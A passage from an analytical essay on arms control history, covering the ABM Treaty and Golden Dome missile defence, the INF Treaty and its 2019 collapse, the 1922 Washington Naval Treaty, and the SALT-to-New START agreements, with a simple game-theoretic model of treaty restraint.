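The treaty allowed each side two sites of up to 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one at a field of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). According to a fact sheet by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional defence. Both sides also agreed not to develop defences based at sea, in the air or in space. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The treaty thus limited ground-based interceptors and came close to renouncing nationwide defence.

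Each side used its own satellites and sensors to check that the other was complying. This was easier than checking for biological weapons, because a nationwide defence needs huge radars that take years to build. The treaty required new early-warning radars to be on a country's borders and face outwards. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building one deep inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Soviet leaders admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, and they dismantled it.

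The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and Russia still runs a successor system there. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota. The US Army declared that site fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it. The army shut down the interceptors in February 1976. Soviet missiles carrying several warheads each could have exhausted the site's 100 interceptors or destroyed the radars that guided them.

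### Three explanations for the treaty

One common explanation of the treaty is that both governments accepted that neither could escape retaliation, and agreed to keep it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) gives roughly this account of the American side, in which the Johnson and Nixon administrations concluded that stopping a large Soviet attack was infeasible and that it was better to negotiate away Soviet incentives to strike first or build more missiles. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. But Soviet leaders had not always agreed. When Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin rejected the idea that defending one's own people was provocative.

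A more sceptical explanation is that the two sides gave up something that didn't work. The closure of the North Dakota site supports this, as does the fact that the interceptors' nuclear warheads could have blinded the system's own radars when they exploded. But poor technology explains why the two sides wanted a treaty only if each also worried that the other's defence might improve.

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, adds a third motive: some officials hoped to gain an advantage. In March 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, proposed Safeguard, a missile defence with a dozen sites. He and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than anything the Soviets could build. That August the Senate split 50–50 over money for the first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie. Laird and Packard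 concluded that Congress would not soon pay for more than two sites, so they backed a strict cap that would hold the Soviets to the same number.

The later conduct of Laird's side suggests that it still wanted missile defences. When Congress seemed ready to fund four sites, it pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site. It then proposed thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos, while the Soviets stayed limited to Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers. Laird's side still got permission to test at agreed ranges and to research new technologies, and a clause letting either party withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. Maurer argues that the treaty gave immediate limits to officials who thought missile defence inherently dangerous and a chance to deploy later to those who wanted an advantage.

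Maurer provides the best evidence of American motives because he shows what officials wanted before they signed. There is much less evidence of Soviet motives. His account is also consistent with the argument about cancellation. Laird accepted the cap because of opposition in Congress, where many members thought Safeguard would be expensive and set off an arms race. The Pentagon's leaders rated the weapon's sole-possession value highly, but enough senators doubted that it would be worth much once the Soviets responded.

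### Why the United States left in 2002

In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that aimed to stop Soviet missiles partly from space. His officials argued that the ABM Treaty allowed tests of some new technologies, but the technologies were not ready, and the treaty was still in force when he left office. President Clinton later tried to amend it to allow a limited defence, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of US withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect six months later.

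By then Washington was most worried about small arsenals. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and American officials expected other hostile states to follow. The cost argument is much weaker against such a state, because the United States could afford several expensive interceptors for each of the few missiles North Korea could afford.

The technology had also improved. New interceptors destroyed a warhead by colliding with it, without a nuclear explosion. Prototypes of the American national missile defence hit their targets in three of five tests between October 1999 and December 2001, although the tests were far easier than defending against a real attack.

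Russia had also become much weaker. Its old missiles were wearing out, and it had little money to replace them. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In the game's terms, Bush had reason to think C, the loss once the rival responded, had become small. This fits the military-value claim quite well, since the United States left the treaty when it no longer expected Russia to offset the weapon.

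### Whether the predicted arms race followed

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did not at first lead to a build-up of offensive weapons. In May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, which further cut their deployed strategic warheads. Russia did abandon START II, an earlier agreement that would have barred it from keeping several warheads on each land-based missile.

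The longer record is more mixed. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defence. One was the Sarmat, a heavy ICBM that he said could reach the United States over the South Pole and so avoid most American radars and interceptors. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) count about 320 silos in three new Chinese missile fields, which outsiders discovered in 2021. China may have built them partly because of American defences, but it also had reason to fear a strike on its small force by accurate American missiles, whether or not the United States had missile defences.

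These years are a weak test of the prediction that a large missile defence leads to a large build-up of warheads in response, because nobody had built a large defence. The United States had only 44 interceptors in Alaska and California by the end of 2017, far too few to stop a Russian attack. Russia still spent money on ways around American defences, which suggests that it was planning for stronger defences in the future.

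### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a much larger defence in January 2025. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is meant to stop missiles from Russia and China as well as from smaller states. It would include interceptors in orbit to hit missiles while their engines are still burning.

Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment most of them are too far from a given launch site to intercept a missile. Atmospheric drag also brings them down after about five years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost of a system like the one Trump ordered at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to the office's figures for the space layer, reported in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, engaging ten missiles at once would take 7,800 interceptors at an average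 of $22 million each. Keeping that many in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites and $743 billion, or roughly $74 billion for each of the ten missiles, which is far more than any missile costs to build. The cost of engaging an eleventh would depend on where it was launched, because missiles fired from far apart come within reach of different satellites.

Stein and colleagues show how much such estimates depend on the target. They calculate that a defence against the Sarmat alone might cost only about $4 billion up front, partly because the missile burns slowly. But that figure assumes each interceptor costs $1.3 million, which they consider unrealistically low, and most of the Sarmat's warheads would still get through. An attacker could also shoot at the satellites. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that undefended interceptors in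 orbit would cost about 40 times as much as the small ground-launched weapons used to destroy them.

Supporters answer that restraint would achieve little. *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the United States should rely on superiority rather than on the hope that Russia and China will stop expanding their forces. China's build-up began well before Golden Dome, which weakens the claim that American restraint would limit the size of China's forces. But interceptors are still no cheaper than the missiles they have to stop.

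The programme's first goals are narrower than Trump's order. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage should deter a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a strike aimed at killing American leaders. A second stage is due in 2035. Guetlein had told senators in April that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats could not work in the long run. He puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that the Space Force expects to test prototype orbital interceptors in flight from 2027 and could start buying them in 2030.

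Funding problems may slow Golden Dome. In November 2026 Senate appropriators cut a $17 billion request for the programme in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The Republican-led committee said that relying on reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget bills by simple majority, threatened the programme's success. The programme's deputy director said that week that work was continuing with the previous year's money.

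### Russian and Chinese responses

Russia and China have jointly objected to the American "Golden Dome" missile defence plans. In May 2025 they accused Washington of seeking the ability to strike first, as Liang (2025) reports in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*. In May 2026 they said that the plans contradicted the link between offensive and defensive weapons on which stability depends (text in Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*), reasoning that Kosygin had rejected in 1967.

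Russia and China have long had ways to respond to American missile defence other than building their own. In the 1980s, Soviet scientists recommended an "asymmetric response", which combined attacks on the defence with a larger and more varied missile force. Stein and colleagues report that Chinese officials planned to copy it. Both countries have since tested missiles that destroy satellites, and by 2019 at least five of Russia's mobile missile divisions had lasers that dazzle satellites. Most of this predates Golden Dome, so it is hard to say how much the new programme has added to these responses.

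New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Russia and China had said in 2025 that the American shield put "hardly surmountable obstacles" in the way of nuclear arms control. If they meant it, a new agreement on warheads would probably have to limit defences too, as the agreements of 1972 did.

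## Intermediate-range missiles from the INF Treaty of 1987 to its collapse in 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987, made the superpowers destroy missiles that worked well, some of which had entered service only four years earlier. The ABM Treaty had mostly stopped them from building something they did not yet have. The INF Treaty is probably the hardest treaty for supporters of the military-value claim to explain.

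### The SS-20, the Pershing II and the cruise missile

The SS-20 was a Soviet ballistic missile with three nuclear warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union began deploying it in 1976 to replace two older missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5, which carried one warhead each and took hours to prepare. The SS-20 used solid fuel and travelled on a truck, so its crew could hide it in a forest and fire it at short notice. It could hit any port, airfield or headquarters in Western Europe but could not reach Washington. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, and others feared that Moscow could threaten Europe with it and that an American president would hesitate to reply with intercontinental missiles, since doing so would invite an attack on American cities.

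In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 unless talks with Moscow made them unnecessary. Of these, 464 were ground-launched cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that could fly 2,500 kilometres at low altitude to avoid radar but took hours to reach their targets. The other 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles for West Germany. They had a range of about 1,800 kilometres, and a radar in the nose steered the warhead to within about 30 metres of its target.

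Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II most. A missile fired from the United States would have taken about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union, but a Pershing II needed only about ten minutes. In that time Soviet leaders would have had to confirm the warning, decide what to do and send the order. There were too few Pershings to destroy the Soviet missile force, but they might have destroyed its command bunkers. American officials said the missile could not reach Moscow, but Soviet planners believed its range was longer than the official figure, and some of their command posts were closer to the border than Moscow was.

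The SS-20 posed no such threat to the American leadership. In the two-state game, it hurt the Soviet Union more than the United States for both to have intermediate-range missiles, although America's allies were in as much danger as anyone.

### From the zero option to the treaty

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. This "zero option" would have traded missiles that Moscow already had for missiles that NATO had not yet received. Perkovich writes in *No Losers*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, persuaded Reagan to make the offer partly because hawkish administrations sometimes have to look interested in arms control before Congress will pay for new weapons. Reagan also had to respond to the huge crowds protesting against the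 missiles in European cities. Moscow refused the offer, as Perle had probably expected.

In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the Swiss woods. Each side would have kept 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would have given up the Pershing II. Both governments rejected it. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

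Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan agreed in outline to remove these missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere, but the deal failed because Gorbachev tied it to limits on Reagan's missile defence programme. He dropped that condition in February 1987. By July he had agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide and had added shorter-range missiles to the deal. Moscow also wanted West Germany to scrap its own 72 Pershing IA missiles, which carried American warheads, and in August Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed.

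The treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. It did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

| | Range 1,000–5,500 km | Range 500–1,000 km | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 SSC-X-4 cruise missiles | 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23 | 1,846 |
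| United States | 234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles | 169 Pershing IA | 846 |

A total ban was easier to verify than a limit because any missile of the banned type was a violation. If each side had kept 100 warheads outside Europe, a satellite photograph of one SS-20 would not have proved a violation, and the Soviet Union could have moved its mobile launchers west in a crisis.

After decades of refusing foreign inspectors, the Soviet Union let Americans count its missiles, watch their destruction and return at short notice to check that the bases stayed empty. American inspectors also lived outside the Votkinsk missile plant for 13 years, because it made a permitted long-range missile with a first stage similar to the SS-20's. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah in the same way. The United States had at first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but dropped the demand once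 Moscow seemed ready to agree, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American factories. All inspections under the treaty ended in 2001.

### Why both sides gave the missiles up

Before late 1983 the Soviet Union had modern intermediate-range missiles and NATO did not. Once the United States deployed its own, Soviet leaders had a reason to prefer that neither side had them. Gorbachev later wrote that the treaty had removed a pistol from his country's head. Two common explanations for the treaty, that the missiles cancelled each other out and that the West used its deployment as leverage, are therefore closely related. The failure of the 1982 compromise supports both. That deal would have ruled out the Pershing II and left the Soviet Union some SS-20s in Europe, but Soviet leaders rejected it while they could still hope that protesters would stop the American missiles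 without any Soviet concessions.

Perkovich warns, however, that a state that builds weapons as bargaining chips may end up with a larger arsenal than it needed if no deal follows. From 1983 until 1987, both sides were in that position, since they had the missiles but were no safer.

The delay is also hard to explain by military value alone. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union before Gorbachev, faced the same Pershings and did not accept the zero option. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and less military spending, and he agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. His predecessors might have accepted the zero option given more time, since both were ill and died after little more than a year in office. But between 1983 and 1987, the Soviet leadership changed much more than the missiles did.

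Both sides could also do without the missiles fairly easily. The United States kept nuclear bombs on aircraft in Europe, nuclear cruise missiles at sea and submarine warheads assigned to NATO. The Soviet Union could aim some of its intercontinental missiles at European targets. The treaty let each side keep the nuclear warheads and guidance equipment from the missiles it destroyed. All this lowered the missiles' marginal value, but most of these substitutes had already existed in 1979, when both governments thought the new missiles worth building. There was also no other weapon in Europe that matched the Pershing II's speed and accuracy.

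Senior officers on both sides objected to the treaty. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander until June 1987, wanted to keep missiles in Europe that could strike the Soviet Union, even if Moscow scrapped its SS-20s. He thought NATO's missiles deterred a conventional Soviet invasion. The Soviet General Staff resented losing the SS-23. By its account, the missile flew only 400 kilometres, which would have put it outside the treaty, and NATO had nothing comparable to give up in return.

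These objections are the best evidence in the treaty's history against the strong form of the claim, because they show that each side gave up missiles its own commanders still valued. A government's rating of a weapon may matter more than a general's, but the main evidence that these governments rated the missiles low is that they signed the treaty. The weak form fits better, since deployment and substitutes made the missiles easier to give up and Gorbachev was willing to do it.

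### The 9M729 and the American exit

The treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia and a few other former Soviet republics, while China, Pakistan and Iran went on building missiles in the range it banned. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, describes Russia's reaction in *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?* (2021), a paper for CSBA, a Washington think tank. In 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, protested about the treaty to his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld. Two years later he told Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted such missiles in its south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. He said Russia would not put them in the west, but Gates replied, "You are on your own."

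In October 2007 the United States and Russia jointly invited all other countries to join the treaty, but none did. The terms would have been especially bad for China. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Harry Harris, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missiles would have breached the treaty if China had been a party. The treaty exempted missiles carried by ships and aircraft, so a country with a large navy and air force gave up little by joining. China was relying on land-based missiles to keep those forces away.

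Edelman thinks that Russia decided around 2008 to develop missiles with ranges the treaty banned. The dispute centred on the 9M729, a truck-launched cruise missile. The treaty allowed a state to test a sea-based cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land. American intelligence officials said in 2018 that Russia had tested the 9M729 to long range from a fixed launcher and to less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one, so that each test looked legal by itself. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and by early 2017 American officials were saying that Russia had deployed the missile.

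Russia said the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres and made charges of its own, the best known being that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Edelman's CSBA paper dismisses the Russian charges as an attempt to distract from the violation. That may be right about the motive, but the launcher charge had some technical basis. In August 2019, about two weeks after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a similar launcher on land. The Pentagon said the launchers in Romania lacked the equipment to fire Tomahawks.

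The United States completed its withdrawal on 2 August 2019. According to Edelman, it left because it saw no sense in a treaty that limited only two countries when one of them was cheating, and because it thought conventional missiles of these ranges could help deter an attack.

### More valuable missiles, or the wrong parties

Edelman's two reasons point to different causes. The missiles might have become more valuable to the two parties in their rivalry with each other, or each party might have come to want them against somebody else. The two-state game can separate these. Let V be what the weapon gains a state in each period against countries outside the agreement, and suppose that this gain is the same whatever the treaty partner does. A cheat now collects A + V in each of the first k periods and V − C afterwards. Keeping the agreement is still worth 0, so the condition for restraint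 becomes:

d^k ≥ (A + V)/(A + C)

When A is 2, C is 1, k is 1 and V is zero, restraint requires a d of at least 0.67. Doubling A to 4 raises the minimum to 0.80, which a fairly patient government can still meet. If A stays at 2 and V rises to 0.5, the minimum is 0.83, and once V reaches 1, no d below 1 is enough. Each state would then be at least as well off if both had the weapon as if neither did, because its gain against outsiders would make up for its loss to its partner. Better inspections cannot save such a treaty, but including the outsiders might.

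Much of the American case fits a rise in military value (V). John Bolton, who was national security adviser when President Trump decided to leave the treaty, had argued in 2011 that it should either include countries such as China or end. He wrote this three years before the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it. The day after the withdrawal, Mark Esper, the defense secretary, said he wanted to put conventional missiles in Asia, preferably within months. The army first did so in April 2024, when it sent Typhon, a truck-mounted launcher for Tomahawks and SM-6 missiles, to the Philippines.

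In the 1980s intermediate-range missiles mostly carried nuclear warheads. Thirty years later they were accurate enough to hit a particular hangar with a conventional warhead, and China had developed a ballistic missile to attack ships. These changes made the missiles more valuable against any opponent. Critics of the withdrawal pointed out that American ships and aircraft could already carry much the same weapons, but a truck-mounted launcher is cheaper than a destroyer and easier to hide.

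Russia's motives are less clear. Ivanov complained about Russia's southern and eastern neighbours, and Russia had fewer ships than the United States that could fire cruise missiles. Yet Western reports in early 2019 placed some 9M729s near Moscow, within reach of much of Europe, which does not fit his assurance about the west. Perkovich's more general explanation is that when the military balance shifts after a treaty, the side that has lost ground becomes interested in cheating or leaving. Russia may have seen the INF Treaty in this way. He adds that a government without rival parties or a free press may find cheating less risky.

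Missiles held by countries outside the treaty don't alone explain its collapse. Britain, France and China all had nuclear missiles in 1987, and Gorbachev still gave up the SS-20s in Asia, many of which were there because of China. By 2019, other countries had more and better missiles, and Washington saw China as a more important rival.

Negotiators cannot easily solve the problem by inviting more parties. Perkovich describes how India would refuse limits unless China accepted them, and China would refuse unless the United States did, so at least five governments with very different forces would have to agree. He suggests that Washington offer China a trade between missile interceptors and offensive missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres.

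### Moratorium and new deployments

After the treaty ended, President Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed that Russia's 9M729 was already in service. In December 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, Russia proposed that neither it nor the United States place such missiles abroad, or anywhere at home from which they could hit the other's territory. This would have given Russia the same advantage it had with the SS-20, because American missiles would have had to stay out of Europe while Russia could have kept its own near Moscow, from where they could not reach the United States.

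In November 2024 Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry ended the moratorium, saying that the conditions for it "have disappeared", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short intermediate range missiles*. Daily Sabah's *Russia ends nuclear missile moratorium, blaming US moves in Europe* (2025) reports that the ministry pointed in particular to American plans to station Typhon and the Dark Eagle hypersonic missile in Germany. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, which would mean that Russia's figure of 480 kilometres for the missile's range was false.

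In July 2024, Joe Biden and Olaf Scholz announced the deployment of an American long-range missile battalion to Germany, with more than 500 soldiers due to arrive in 2026. The Pentagon cancelled it in May 2026, according to Slayton (2026), in *Pentagon cancels planned deployment of long-range missile unit to Germany*. The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026) attributes the cancellation to a quarrel between Trump and Chancellor Friedrich Merz over the war in Iran. In June, Politico reported that American officials were also reluctant to supply Tomahawks to Germany, because Moscow might retaliate and the Iran war had used up much of the American stock, according to ifeng's *惊人的反转！美国被曝因担忧俄方反应，将取消美德重要合作* (2026). The same Politico report noted that Russia had stationed Oreshnik missiles in Belarus.

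In July Merz announced that Germany would instead buy its own Tomahawks and Typhon launchers, according to Military Times' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Germany strikes deal with U.S. to buy long-range Tomahawk missiles, Merz says* (2026) reports that the letter of intent did not provide for American crews. By autumn the two governments had not formalised the sale. The missile analyst Hoffmann, in *Germany's Tomahawk Procurement*, estimates that the €3.4 billion Berlin has set aside would buy roughly 440 missiles. Internal documents give 2031 as the date of the first delivery, two years later than planned, according to Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026).

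Germany is also working with Britain on missiles that could fly more than 2,000 kilometres. French officials worry that Moscow might misread a conventional German strike and reply with nuclear weapons, according to a Financial Times report cited in Davar's *צרפת דורשת מגרמניה לתאם את מדיניות התקיפות בעומק רוסיה מחשש למלחמה גרעינית*. In 1987, once Kohl had agreed to scrap West Germany's 72 missiles, Moscow could make a deal with Washington alone to remove nearly all the ground-launched missiles of this range facing it in Western Europe. A new deal would have to include several European governments that own or are building such missiles, as well as Ukraine, which is already firing its own long-range missiles at Russia.

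Russia still directs its warnings mainly at Washington. In September 2026 its foreign ministry said that American missiles in Europe, particularly in Norway, would remove the basis for talks on strategic stability, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026). In November European diplomats told the Financial Times that their governments were ready to discuss limits on missile deployments with Russia, as Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) reports. No one has announced a date for such talks, and it is unclear whether Moscow has agreed to let the Europeans take part, according to Fakti.bg's *Financial Times: Europe Ready to Discuss Missile Restrictions with Russia*.

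## Limits instead of abolition for battleships and strategic nuclear arms

The missiles that the superpowers destroyed under the INF Treaty were a small part of their nuclear arsenals. Each side relied mainly on strategic arms, meaning the intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and heavy bombers that could reach the other's homeland. Reagan and Gorbachev talked at Reykjavik about abolishing nuclear weapons, but their governments never agreed to do more than limit strategic arms. Five naval powers had likewise settled for limits on battleships in 1922.

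### Why a state caps a weapon it wants to keep

A navy with 50 battleships facing one with 30 has the same proportional advantage as a navy with 15 facing one with 9. If both governments care mainly about the ratio, they can agree on the smaller fleets and save the price of 56 ships.

A cap also makes a rival's future strength easier to predict. A government that doesn't know how many missiles its rival will have in ten years tends to plan for the highest estimate, and the rival then plans in response. The Independent's *Trump rejects Putin’s offer to extend New START nuclear treaty* reports security analysts' worry that without a treaty Russia and the United States will build for the worst case.

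Coe and Vaynman argue that cheating shifts the balance of power less under a cap than under a ban. A hundred hidden warheads, for example, would add only about 6 per cent to a force of 1,550. A cap also leaves both sides armed against countries outside the agreement. Missiles held by such countries were one reason the INF Treaty collapsed.

### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan, which had fought on the same side, were each planning a new generation of capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but usually more thinly armoured battlecruisers. President Wilson's administration wanted a fleet of 50 modern capital ships. Japan had approved a programme of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and its navy took roughly a third of the national budget in 1921. Britain still had the largest navy but could hardly afford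 to replace it.

At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers stop building capital ships for ten years and scrap many of those they had. Five powers signed a treaty close to his proposal on 6 February 1922. One of the aims stated in its preamble is "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

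| | Capital ships kept at first | Existing or planned ships given up | Eventual ceiling, capital ships | Ceiling, aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 30 | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| British Empire | 22 | 23 | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons |
| Japan | 10 | 17 | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons |
| France | 10 | None | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Italy | 10 | None | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons |

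The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total capital ship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Each country had to make its surplus ships unfit for combat within six months after the treaty took effect, and finish sinking them, breaking them up or converting them to targets within eighteen. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in a dockyard, where foreign naval attachés would hear about it.

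Japan's acceptance of 60 per cent of the American tonnage needs explaining, because its naval staff had wanted 70. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about half as large again as the defending fleet. With 70 per cent, Japan would face an American fleet 43 per cent larger than its own, but with 60 per cent the American margin would be 67 per cent. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, took the lower figure because he expected Japan to do worse in an open race. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that mutual limits would shrink the American fleet too. (American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes knew how far Tokyo would give way.)

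In return, Japan got a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. An American fleet would therefore have had to fight far from a well-defended dockyard. Schelling later recommended packages of this sort, in which one term offsets the bias of another.

Britain also wanted to abolish the submarine, which had threatened its food supply during the war. France refused and asked for 90,000 tons of submarines. Nobody proposed abolishing the battleship, which every major navy still regarded as the measure of its strength. Britain was willing to ban a weapon that mostly helped its enemies but would only cap the one it prized, as the military-value claim predicts.

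### Cruisers and Japan's exit

Between the signing of the treaty and the end of 1936, the three largest navies laid down only two battleships, the British *Nelson* and *Rodney*, both of which the treaty allowed. The Japanese navy's share of the national budget fell to about a fifth by 1923. Some of these savings would probably have come without a treaty, because Congress had turned against Wilson's programme and Britain was cutting spending in a recession. Still, each government could cut more safely when it knew the others were cutting too.

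Navies continued to compete in cruisers because the treaty didn't cap their total, only limiting each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Britain had suggested those figures so it could keep a class it was already building. They soon became the standard, since no navy wanted a new cruiser weaker than its rivals' best. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a cap because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones.

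The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set totals for American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also extended the pause in battleship building through 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy were not bound by the cruiser limits.

In Japan the London treaty strengthened a group of officers called the Fleet Faction, who saw the inferior ratio as an insult and a danger. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, which made a clash with the United States more likely. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, and when Britain and the United States refused, it gave notice on 29 December that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed two years later. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after it lapsed, and that November Japan began the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice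 the old size limit.

Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had wanted Japan to stay in the naval treaties. He said the ratio suited Japan because it restricted the other powers, and he had seen enough of Detroit's car factories to believe that America could outbuild Japan by far more than five to three. He was right, and in July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the authorised American fleet by about 70 per cent, an expansion Japan could not match.

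The cap on battleships lasted about fourteen years and achieved most of its aims. Its early success was partly luck, because none of the three main parties had a quarrel in the 1920s that it was ready to fight over. Once Japan had one, its government no longer valued predictable fleets or lower spending enough to accept a smaller fleet than the other two.

### From SALT I to New START

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969, when the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles. The table lists the five main agreements that followed. The last three aimed at reductions. START stands for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. The final column shows all the warheads in each country's military stockpile, including short-range weapons that none of these agreements covered, but not retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The Soviet and Russian figures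 are rough outside estimates.

| Agreement | Main limits | Verification | Fate | American and Soviet or Russian warheads at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile launchers held to about 1,700 American and 2,350 Soviet | Each side's own satellites and sensors | Expired in 1977, but both sides kept to it | 26,500 and 15,000 |
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Satellites, plus a ban on coding missile-test signals to hinder checks | Never ratified. Both sides largely observed it until the United States exceeded a limit in 1986 | 24,100 and 28,000 |
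| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers each, with 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules | Data exchanges, on-site inspections, monitors at missile plants | In force from 1994, expired in 2009 | 19,000 and 30,000 |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by the end of 2012 | None of its own | Replaced by New START in 2011 | 10,500 and 10,000 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year | Extended in 2021, suspended by Russia in 2023, expired on 5 February 2026 | 5,100 and 5,000 |

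The methods of verification grew more intrusive over time, apart from the Moscow Treaty. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the two countries tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. He finds no known case in which the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START I and New START missed a major violation. (A violation that nobody ever found would not appear in such a record.)

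### How much of the fall came from treaties

The two countries had about 63,000 warheads between them in 1986 and about 8,000 by 2025. The timing of this decline doesn't fit the treaties very well, which is a reason to doubt that they caused it.

The Soviet nuclear stockpile more than doubled while SALT I and SALT II were limiting launchers. SALT I did not cap warheads, and both sides fitted more of them to each missile. Later treaties required the removal of missiles, silos, submarines and bombers, or limited the warheads ready for use, but they did not require either side to destroy warheads, and the surplus could be stored.

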